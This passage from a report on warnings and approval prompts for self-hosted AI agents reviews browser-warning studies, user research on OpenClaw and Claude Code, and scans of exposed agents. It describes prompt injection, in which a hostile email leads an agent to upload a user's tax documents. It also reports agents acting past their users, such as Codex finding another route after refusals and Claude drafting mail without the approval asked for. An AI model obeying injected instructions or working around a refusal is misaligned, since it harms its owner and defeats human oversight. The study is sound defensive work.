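The list is more specific and useful than the page's closing sentence, which tells readers to "maintain good security practices". However, the list mixes a strong protection, the virtual machine, with habits that depend on the owner's attention, and Anthropic doesn't indicate which practice matters most. Reporting suspicious behavior, for example, may come too late to protect the person who reports it.

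### Whether an honest hedge is enough

A developer could argue that such a hedge is true and tells readers all they need to be adequately cautious. On this view, readers who know that some attacks get through can decide how much the risk matters to them and choose their settings accordingly, and more detail would only reduce trust.

The sentence is at least true. A promise of complete protection would be worse, because an owner who believed it would have no reason to limit the agent.

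It is less certain that readers learn from the hedged wording that attacks get through. They may not notice the hedge, just as the BBC's readers and others barely noticed "estimated". Those who do may take it as something every software company writes. "Attacks" is also a broad word, and a beginner could think of viruses or stolen passwords but not of an email containing instructions for the agent.

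The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who know about a risk can decide how much it matters. To decide that, they need some idea of how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage it would do, and the hedge includes neither. An owner might accept a garbled summary but never the loss of a tax return, and the sentence doesn't indicate which could happen.

Even an owner who concludes that the risk is too high may not choose better settings. Among the Yale students who had read that tetanus was dangerous, very few of those without a plan went to the health center, although all of them could have, and walking across a campus is easier than changing an agent's sandbox.

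The experiments on official statistics offer little evidence that detail damages trust. Numerical ranges did less harm than explicit verbal admissions of uncertainty, so a developer worried about trust has a reason to prefer numbers. Describing the possible damage might reduce trust more, but the owner needs that information however much trust the developer loses.

The argument holds for readers such as security engineers. When they read that no system is completely immune, they can work out from experience what the agent can reach, what an attacker would want and which control would stop it, so they need hardly any warning. A hobbyist who can't work this out learns only that some risk remains.

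The argument that a warning is meant to put people on notice, after which they are responsible for their own choices, is about who should bear the blame. Even if a developer who makes this argument is right, it gives no reason to think that people on notice will be more careful.

### One hedge rewritten

For example, Anthropic closes Claude Code's security page with the sentence, "While these protections significantly reduce risk, no system is completely immune to all attacks." The version below includes a condition, a consequence and an action. It is an illustration and has not been tested against the original.

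If Claude Code reads a file, web page or email that someone else wrote, hidden instructions in it can make Claude Code send your private files to a stranger. You can limit the damage by first turning on the sandbox, allowing only the websites the task needs, and disconnecting any tool that can send messages, but hidden instructions can still make the agent give you false information.

The condition in the rewrite comes from Anthropic's deployment guide, where Anthropic defines prompt injection as "instructions embedded in content" that agents process. The rewrite puts this in terms of things an owner will recognize. The consequence keeps the word "can" because it describes the likelihood accurately, and it directs attention to the attack succeeding. The last sentence still hedges about how complete the protection is, but it specifies what risk remains so that an owner who turns on the sandbox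 doesn't conclude that the danger is over.

The rewrite leaves out the attack rate on purpose, so it would stay accurate through many model releases.

The rewritten warning also has drawbacks. It is nearly three times as long as the original and the good-practice advice after it combined, so more people may skip it. Its condition applies to almost every session, since coding agents constantly read files that other people wrote, and a warning that always applies is easy to ignore. The action it recommends also requires owners to give something up. Someone who uses Claude Code to answer mail can't disconnect the tool that sends it, and would need different advice, such as requiring approval for each message.

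A developer could test whether the longer version works by showing each version to a random half of new users and checking a week later how many in each group had turned on the sandbox. Asking people whether they felt warned would be easier but much less informative, since people can report being influenced by a disclaimer even when the text they read had no disclaimer.

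## Browser warnings and agent approval requests

Browser developers have run experiments like this on their own users. A browser shows a full-page warning when a site is on a list of those that spread malicious software (malware) or steal passwords (phishing), or when the browser can't confirm that a connection is private. Researchers call this last kind an SSL warning, after a protocol for encrypting web traffic. The user has to leave or click through, so researchers can count how many people do each.

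Approval requests from agents also make people stop and answer. Few experiments have tested these requests, so the browser studies are a useful place to start.

### Twenty-five million warnings

In early laboratory studies, most people clicked through SSL warnings. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, showed the warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. According to the summary in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90 percent of participants continued past the Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 warnings on a bank's website, and 55 percent continued past the Firefox 3 warning. The rates were slightly higher on a library's website for all three browsers.

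The laboratory setting probably inflated these figures. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them, some because they felt safe there and others because they wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt instead studied warnings people saw during ordinary browsing. In mid-2013 they recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using statistics that people had agreed to share. The table shows the percentage of warnings that people clicked through.

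| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most malware and phishing warnings, so they don't always ignore security messages. They obeyed Chrome's SSL warning much less often, and false alarms may be part of the reason. The lists of malware and phishing sites contain very few mistakes, but an SSL warning often means only that a server is misconfigured. Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Someone who visited one misconfigured site nine times would click through nine warnings in Chrome and one in Firefox.

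Other results fit the idea that frequent warnings lose their effect. The most common SSL error made up 56 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 82 percent of the time. Expired certificates made up 18 percent of the warnings, and people clicked through those 57 percent of the time. People also dismissed the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue, though they couldn't follow individuals over time.

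Nearly half of the users who clicked through an SSL warning in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on 1.6 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody opened "Technical Details" in nearly 11,000 Firefox SSL warnings. These results suggest that few operators may read the full explanation of OpenClaw's installation warning, because most of it is behind a link.

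Technical skill didn't seem to make people more likely to heed browser warnings. Linux users clicked through 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may feel more confident or find warnings patronizing, but they assumed without testing that Linux users are more skilled. Many hobbyists who install an agent from a terminal probably resemble these Linux users.

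### A new text and a new layout

Google then tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes the redesign, which appeared in Chrome in 2014. The team's first goal was for users to understand the danger and decide for themselves. The second was for users to follow the warning to safety even if they didn't understand it.

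The old text referred to a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages and credit cards. Its reading level was roughly sixth grade, down from eleventh.

The researchers tested the text with 7,537 responses to one-question surveys, which people answered to get past a paywall. One question asked what could happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7 percent of people answered correctly, and the new text raised that to 49.2 percent. Because there were only two options, random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

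The new text was no better at explaining which data was at risk. When the warning was about a bank's website, 18 percent of respondents correctly chose only bank statements, while 65 percent chose an answer that also included documents on their computer and photos their friends had posted.

In a separate experiment, the researchers showed different versions of the warning to people using pre-release versions of Chrome. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site. The link to continue was in gray text and appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Each version had a sample of more than 4,000.

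| Text | Layout | Share that stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added about one percentage point, and the layout added 26 more. Yellow did worse than gray, although the researchers had expected it to do better because it signals danger. They didn't test the old text in the new layout, so the layout's effect may have depended on the clearer text. The button for continuing was also slightly larger when the new text appeared in the old layout, which could have hidden a small benefit from the wording.

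When Google released the gray version to everyone, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. Most users still didn't understand the danger, but the gray version made the safe choice easier.

Hiding the unsafe option doesn't by itself stop people from choosing it. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet people clicked through Chrome's more often. Making a warning too hard to dismiss can also lead people to look for a way around it. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, some participants had so much trouble getting past Firefox's warning that they asked to use another browser.

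### What repetition does to attention

Chrome's new warning may have stayed effective partly because people seldom saw it. Felt and colleagues report that most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, measured people's brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with more repetition. Responses to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time, declined much less, both in the brain scans and in an experiment that tracked mouse movements.

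Two later studies lasted longer. In one, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues combined brain scans with eye tracking over five days. Attention to the warnings fell over the week and recovered only partly between days, but the changing warnings held more attention throughout.

A brain scan can't show whether people make worse decisions, so *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also included a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. People obeyed the standard warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed. Obedience fell much more slowly among those who saw changing warnings and was still high at the end.

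Agent developers could therefore vary how their approval requests look. But nobody in these experiments was supervising an agent, and a changing appearance only keeps people looking at a request, without helping them understand a shell command. There may also be too many requests for any design to overcome. An operator whose agent requests approval every ten seconds sees twelve requests in two minutes, which is as many SSL warnings as a Chrome user would see in a year at one a month.

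### How practitioners say they answer

One software practitioner used that ten-second figure to explain why constant approval "defeats the point of being faster". Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed this practitioner and 17 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), then surveyed 115 more. They asked 107 of the survey respondents what they do with approval requests and let them choose more than one answer.

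| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures are self-reported, and few people like to describe themselves as careless, so the real rates of skimming and approving by default are probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were always similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

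About 77 percent of the practitioners check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 percent do so for anything unexpected. Ninety-eight percent are more willing to approve read-only actions.

These habits are sensible for catching an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, but they are less suited to prompt injection. Suppose a hostile email makes the agent look for its owner's tax documents and upload them. The agent first asks to read a file, which is the kind of request practitioners are most willing to approve. It then asks to send data to a web address, which changes nothing on the computer and may not look like a write or a deletion.

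Two-thirds of respondents said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. An owner who followed either rule would stop the attack, provided the request clearly identified the file the agent wanted and the owner read that part.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set by refusing. Agents often look for another way to finish a task, and this can be useful. But if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, the operator may have to recognize the same attack several times.

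The survey reached professional developers through industry contacts and social media, so it may not represent hobbyists. Many hobbyists probably find a shell command harder to read than these respondents do, but a hobbyist who uses an agent for an hour each evening may face fewer requests than someone who works with one all day.

### Eighteen actions in one day

An experiment can show what people approve, regardless of what they say about themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions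 to help with a travel budget.

Participants supervised the agent in one of three ways:

- 34 people approved or refused every action
- 44 people answered only the requests that a language model had passed on to them, and the other actions ran automatically
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information

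The requests described each action in plain language, including any recipient, amount or data involved. The table shows how often people approved the seven overreaching actions when prompted.

| Overreaching action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model flagged it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
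| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who answered every request approved 40 percent of the overreach, or 32 percent excluding the phone call to the airport, which most people seem to have thought harmless. They also approved 94 percent of the necessary actions, so they could clearly tell the two kinds apart. In this group, approval requests stopped about 60 percent of the overreach, all of which would have gone ahead if the agent had never asked.

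Participants who had set their own rules were the only group to approve most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they had to make most decisions while the agent was working. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the participant's explicit approval. All but two of the 35 participants approved at least one overreaching action.

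It isn't clear why this group was so permissive. Its members never saw requests in categories they had ruled out, so they may have minded the remaining ones least. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 percent of the overreach went ahead even counting the automatic refusals, compared with 40 percent among people who answered every request. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment didn't test this.

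Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it can look like a cautious choice between "allow" and "never". No task that day required private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Before the simulated day began, participants had also answered questions about particular actions. People in this group were later asked 56 times to approve an overreaching action to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved it 24 times.

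Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. No real money or messages were at stake, and real stakes could make operators more careful. But a hobbyist often has to judge a raw shell command, which is harder than judging a plain sentence, and an attacker would try to make the command look routine. The experiment involved no attacker, so it can't show how often people would approve a request from a hijacked agent. Participants also answered no more than 18 requests in about 11 minutes, too few to produce the habituation that could develop over weeks.

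### When a model chooses what to ask about

A common remedy for approval fatigue is to have a model screen the actions, so that people see fewer requests and take each one more seriously. In Yan's experiment, the model forwarded ten of the 18 actions to participants, including all seven cases of overreach, where the agent tried to do something they hadn't asked for. These participants still approved 46 percent of the overreach, no less than participants who had to answer all 18 requests.

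Getting fewer requests didn't make these participants more careful. They saw the same descriptions as the other groups, with no explanation of why an action needed attention. An explanation such as "you asked for a summary, but this sends a file" might have helped.

If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. This lends some support to Claude Code's auto mode. But the test included only seven cases of overreach, which is very few, and nobody was trying to deceive the model. Yan also cites a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous user instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that needed approval.

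### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most requests are for things the user wants, so the approval rate can't show whether people are careful.

Suppose that one request in 100 is bad and that people approve 94 percent of the good ones, as Yan's participants did. If they refuse every bad request, their overall approval rate is

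0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 93.1%

If they approve 40 percent of the bad requests, it is

0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.40 ≈ 93.5%

The two rates are almost the same, although the first group stops every bad action and the second lets two in five through. An approval rate close to 100 percent would be just as ambiguous if bad requests were rare enough. To learn whether approval requests protect people, a developer would have to insert harmless test requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

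Nor can operators tell from a thousand harmless approvals whether they would notice a bad request.

### Control that is partly an appearance

Approval requests can also protect people less than the settings suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. They found that the products tended either to interrupt the user often or to let a model make the decision, with little explanation and few ways to control it.

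In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions in agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's servers. The agent could open Gmail in that browser without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode.

With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting switched on, Claude created an email draft without asking. A technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Although a draft does little harm and the inference may have been reasonable, a user who wanted to approve every action could not require it, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

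In Claude Cowork, new sessions started without the permissions of earlier ones, but an old session kept any folder access the user had given it, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app.

Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the products' internal code, and the companies may have changed these details since. Their findings still matter for documentation, because an owner who selects "Needs approval" will rely on the software always requesting approval. An owner's sense of control is also weak evidence of safety. In Yan's experiment, people in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that let most of the overreach through.

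### Where the comparison with browsers breaks down

Some findings from the browser studies apply to approval requests. People answer quickly, rarely follow links to more information, and pay less attention to messages they have seen before. Approval requests also differ from browser warnings, mostly in ways that make the requests harder to answer well.

| | Browser warning | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
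| Trigger | A sign of a particular danger | A type of action, usually harmless |
| Frequency | Once a month or less for most Chrome users' SSL warnings | Sometimes every few seconds |
| Cost of refusing | Usually one web page | The task stops, or the agent tries another way |
| Source of the text | The browser's developers | Often a command that the model wrote |
| Question for the user | Is this site or connection safe? | Does this action belong to my task? |

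The most important difference between malware warnings and approval requests may be what triggers them. A browser shows a malware warning because the site is on a list that is nearly always right, so obeying the warning is nearly always the right choice. A typical approval request appears because the agent is about to run a command, and most commands are part of the job. Approval requests are therefore more like Chrome's old SSL warning, which had many false alarms and which people clicked through 70 percent of the time.

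Design can also do less for approval requests than for browser warnings, because refusing a request can stop work the operator wants. Google could make leaving the site the bright blue button because leaving is safe and the user loses little by it. If an agent's developers highlighted "refuse" on every request, they would steer operators away from the work those operators had asked for. Operators would soon learn to look for the other button or turn the requests off. In Yan's experiment, the rules set to "never" blocked eleven necessary actions along with the overreach.

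A developer could still highlight the option to refuse in some cases, such as when an agent wants to send a file to an address it has never used. Claude Code instead lets users switch to auto mode from within an approval prompt, which makes it easy to hand the reviewing to a classifier.

An attacker who hijacks the model can also influence the command shown in an approval request, whereas a website can't rewrite the browser's warning about it. An operator who reads every word of the request may still miss a harmful addition to the command.

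Approval requests are easier to judge than browser warnings in one respect. An operator usually knows what task the agent is doing, while someone who sees an SSL warning has little to go on. It is easier to decide whether summarizing mail requires uploading a tax return than whether to trust a certificate. The operator can use this knowledge if the request shows the file and the destination in plain words, but not if it shows a long shell command.

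### Advice to review every command

Anthropic's advice to review suggested commands before approving them is reasonable for someone who runs only a few. As a main defense for a busy agent, it requires more attention than the habituation studies and practitioners' own accounts suggest people give.

Developers have good reason to offer approval requests and to recommend them over no review, because stopping 60 percent of unwanted actions is much better than stopping none. But partial protection doesn't justify counting approval requests as an enforced control. An owner estimating the possible damage from an attack should assume that they will one day approve the wrong request.

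The documentation should therefore first present limits that work without the owner's attention. If the agent never has to send mail, its owner should remove the mail-sending tool instead of setting it to "ask". If the agent has to run many commands, a sandbox can confine them without requiring approval for each one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. That willingness makes sense if the environment also limits where data can go. A sandbox with private files inside and an open network connection would make people relax without protecting those files.

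Approval requests are most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending a message to a new recipient. The operator then sees few enough requests to keep paying attention, and each is important enough to justify the interruption. For easily reversed actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, so that the work doesn't stop every time.

Developers could also replace "review suggested commands" with something an operator can check. For a mail agent, the instruction might be to look at which file is leaving the computer and where it is going, and to refuse if the task needs neither the file nor that destination. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether the action can be undone. This would help operators notice that an upload is permanent, even though it leaves every file on their computer unchanged.

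The documentation should also explain what to do after refusing a request. If the request makes no sense for the task, the agent may be following instructions from something it has read. Refusing one command leaves those instructions in the conversation, so the model may propose a different command for the same purpose. The operator should end the session, find out what the agent had just read, and start again without it.

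## What people who run their own agents know and do

Operators will only think to end a suspicious session if they know that their agent may follow instructions in an email or a web page. Few researchers have asked operators what they know. The evidence comes from Reddit posts, some small studies, internet scans and one well-known accident. Many of the people in the studies had never run their own agent.

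### Who hosts software at home

People ran their own software at home long before agents existed, for example to store files or passwords without relying on a company. *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds* (2024), by Gröber, Lenau and colleagues, reports two large surveys, one of which estimated how common such private hosting is in the United States. Gröber and colleagues found that private hosting was associated with having IT skills and an IT background, liking technology and seeing oneself as a "maker".

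People with these skills don't always have a clear idea of the threats. *To Cloud or not to Cloud* reports a survey of 994 users of a popular self-hosting suite and interviews with 41 commercial, non-profit and private users. Some were exemplary, but a significant share had no structured approach to security. Many relied on catch-all measures such as firewalls and backups without considering which threats these address. Doing the same would leave an agent's owner exposed, because a firewall doesn't stop the agent from fetching a hostile email and a backup can't retrieve a tax return that the agent has sent to a stranger.

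OpenClaw may also attract a different kind of host, because it takes only minutes to install. No representative survey of people who host agents seems to exist yet. The closest is *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), which surveyed 436 people who said they had used OpenClaw, recruited through a survey platform and online communities for AI tools. They were not typical of the public, since 59 percent had a postgraduate degree and 42 percent were students. The survey didn't ask whether respondents had installed the agent themselves.

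Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their intention to keep using OpenClaw averaged 3.90, but perceived risk averaged 3.18, just above the neutral midpoint. One of the three statements about risk was "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks." OpenClaw's early setup program had required owners to confirm that the software was "inherently risky", so any respondents who installed it that way had confirmed a stronger statement than the three in the survey.

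Du found that people who perceived more risk distrusted OpenClaw more, and that those who distrusted it more had a weaker intention to use it. But the survey had no questions about sandboxes, tools or connected accounts, so an owner who had confined the agent to a container could have given the same answers as one who had given it access to everything.

### Seventy-three thousand posts

In a much larger study, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), Ma, Yang and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between January 31 and April 26, 2026. They used a language model to pick out 187,479 that described the writer's own experience of using the agent or trying to use it.

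In a second step, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini identified the value that mattered most to the writer of each post, such as autonomy, cost or security, and which part of the agent was involved. It also recorded whether the post described this value as met and any outcome the writer reported. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts and comments, of which 44,767 reported an outcome.

In a test with 50 posts, the model's first step found 78 percent of the first-person accounts that human readers had identified. For the second step, six people working in pairs reviewed 400 posts, and the model's labels were at least 90 percent accurate on each measure, though less reliable for some rarer categories. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy because the reviewers could see its labels while making their own decisions, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine the coding rules.

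The model assigned "risk exposure", one of the rarer outcomes, to 1,026 posts, or 2.3 percent of those with an outcome. Nearly seven times as many posts were about the money and other resources the agent used.

Only 10.7 percent of the risk posts, about 110, described what the writer valued as met, compared with 67.7 percent of posts about how well the agent had done a task. The low figure is partly a result of how the risk category is defined. It covers harm that a post reports or clearly anticipates, and people who write about such harm will nearly always describe something they care about as threatened. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenClaw had harmed nine in ten users.

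Ma and colleagues closely read risk posts about what the agent could reach, and found that people wrote more about the access they had granted than about harm they had suffered. One person was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". These people were considering possible damage before it happened, as adequate caution requires. However, this finding comes from 20 excerpts out of 719 posts, which one researcher read and sorted in discussion with the team.

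Some people acted on such worries. One put OpenClaw on LightSail, Amazon's server rental service, to keep it away from personal files. Another let the agent contact people only on the condition that "nothing sends without a human". But Ma and colleagues found that users posting about what the agent could do on its own were giving it more and more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. The worried posts and the enthusiastic ones may come from different people, so they don't show that anyone acted against their own fears.

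### What people don't post

Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so a single enthusiast could have written hundreds of them. The writers were also early adopters who had something to report, while an owner whose sandbox had worked without trouble for two months had little reason to post.

An owner who did not notice their agent sending out tax documents would not have reported it, so the shortage of reported harm is weak evidence that harm was rare. The researchers also had no record of the writers' settings. Without a count of OpenClaw users, they could not work out how common any problem was.

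A smaller study looked specifically for security problems. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, started from more than 25,000 posts in 13 Reddit communities between January and July. Two language models selected 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern, fewer than one in 150. The replies to those posts contained 543 practical suggestions:

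| Advice | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate it, for example in a container | 17% |
| Monitor what it does | 14% |
| Check add-ons before installing them | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
| Require human approval | 10% |
| Restrict network access | 10% |

Good advice was available outside the official documentation. The two most common kinds of advice were mostly enforced controls, and human approval was much less common. At least one writer also described the danger precisely, warning that "a malicious email, webpage, or document" could make the agent leak data or run commands.

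People don't always follow the advice they give, though. Someone who writes "Never run this on bare metal" (directly on a computer, without a container) may not use a container at home. People who open a thread about security are also probably more interested in the subject than the average owner.

Many readers will also rely on other people's judgment. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes an exercise on skills, which are agent add-ons made largely of written instructions. Before the exercise, seven of the 11 students who gave feedback said they would rely on others' judgment when deciding whether to approve a new tool or skill, and five said they would check whether it asked for more access than it needed. Few mentioned what makes skills different from ordinary software. Afterwards, six were more specific about what to check, and one pointed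 out that a skill's instructions can be dangerous even if its code is harmless.

### Ten beginners with a guided check

People who believe a warning still have to find the right settings. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) tested whether beginners could do this with help. They recruited ten people with no professional programming or system administration experience and gave them Aegis4All, a skill the researchers wrote for OpenClaw.

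Each participant typed "safe check" to get a scored report on the agent's settings. They then had the skill add safety rules to the agent's instructions, consulted its repair guides, fixed what they could and scanned again.

All ten people ran the scan without help and made at least one repair, and the average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100. Six of the seven who said they basically understood the guides completed all the repairs, while none of the three who found the guides confusing did.

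The participants also rated their own knowledge and attitudes from 1 to 5 before and after the exercise. Confidence in changing the configuration rose from 2.4 to 2.9 but was still the lowest of the eight ratings. Self-rated awareness of risk fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Participants explained that the exercise had exposed gaps in what they thought they knew, so for them a lower rating was probably more accurate.

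The study had no comparison group, and the researchers' own tool produced the scores. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean much protection against a hostile email. When Zheng and colleagues tried the skill on a Linux computer, the score rose from 58 to 76. They list repairs to message permissions, group chats and logging, but not to the sandbox, which the first scan reported as off. An owner could be pleased with the 18-point gain while the agent still ran shell commands with access to the tax documents. The safety rules the skill adds are only a prompt-based defense.

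Most of these participants did not run their own agents. In the background questionnaire, one reported limited experience with agent tools, including OpenClaw, though the researchers later mention a small number who had recently started using it. The results suggest what beginners can do in a guided session, but not what they would do alone at home.

### Twenty students and an email

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen report a study with 20 computer science undergraduates, none of whom had used OpenClaw. The students gave it five everyday tasks on a computer the researchers had set up with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

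| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to pause for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call cases like this "delegation regret", where people are satisfied with the result but wish the agent had not acted without permission.

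The students were sensibly cautious about outgoing messages, and that caution could stop an agent from emailing the tax documents to a stranger. They were much more relaxed about letting the agent read files, but prompt injections reach an agent through what it reads. None of the five tasks involved hostile text, so the study can't show whether the students would have recognized an attack or known that one was possible.

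Afterwards, the students tended to agree that they would be comfortable using OpenClaw only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5), but none of them had to set up a sandbox. Their answers may not predict what they would do, since people in Yan's experiment with approval requests approved many actions to which they had earlier answered "never".

The studies of OpenClaw users therefore include very few people whom researchers watched managing an agent of their own:

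| Study | People | Did they host an agent? | Did the researchers check settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | An unknown number of Reddit users | Many did, by their own account | No |
| Akhond and colleagues | Writers of 162 posts and the replies | Many did, by their own account | No |
| Du | 436 people who had used OpenClaw | Unknown | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 beginners | A few at most | Yes, during the session |
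| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 students | No | No, the researchers chose them |

The survey by Salerno and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they selected software practitioners by job role.

### Counting agents from the outside

Internet scans show how owners have actually set up their agents. Censys published the original count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. It searched for web pages with the control panel's title under OpenClaw's two earlier names and found 21,639 on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most of the panels could be reached from anywhere but still asked for a token, which works like a password.

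Other counts of exposed OpenClaw instances soon followed. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives more than 30,000 for the period from January 27 to February 8. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses hosted more than one.

By late March, counts of OpenClaw machines exposed to the internet no longer agreed. Claw Times describes an interview in which a Cato Networks executive searched Censys and found almost half a million, about twice as many as a week earlier. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for March 31. That figure includes only machines that responded to a probe and could be identified as running OpenClaw. The search in the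 interview may have included looser matches or counted some machines several times. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes an undated public list with 605,904 entries.

The count of 63,070 seems to be the latest with both a date and a clear method. CyberDesserts reports that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February, and attributes this partly to public scrutiny and repeated security warnings. If that is right, it is the best sign so far that warnings changed what owners did. But owners may also have lost interest and switched their agents off, and different counting methods can produce different totals even if behavior hasn't changed.

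Sources disagree even about the default setting. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a new installation accepts connections from every network, and one Reddit user in Ma and colleagues' study believed the same. According to Censys and OpenClaw's own documentation, it accepts only local connections. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, attributes the exposure to Docker setup mistakes, cloud installations and owners' deliberate choices. These causes could explain why some owners found an open gateway they didn't remember opening.

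A scan can find an open gateway, but it can't tell how cautious the owner is about prompt injection. Three hypothetical owners show the difference:

| Setup | Would a scan find it? | What a hostile email could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop with default network settings, a mailbox, a shell and tax documents | No | The mailbox and the tax documents |
| A rented server with an open gateway and a mailbox, but no personal files | Yes | The mailbox and the server |
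| A rented server with an open gateway and no mailbox | Yes | Nothing by this route, though web pages can carry instructions too |

The first owner is in the most danger from the email but doesn't appear in any count of exposed agents. The Reddit user who rented a server to protect personal files could be counted after one mistake in the network settings. Censys found that at least 30 percent of exposed agents were on Alibaba's cloud service, although it warns that its view may be skewed. Many of these agents were therefore not on home computers, and a scan doesn't show whether a hobbyist or a company was running them.

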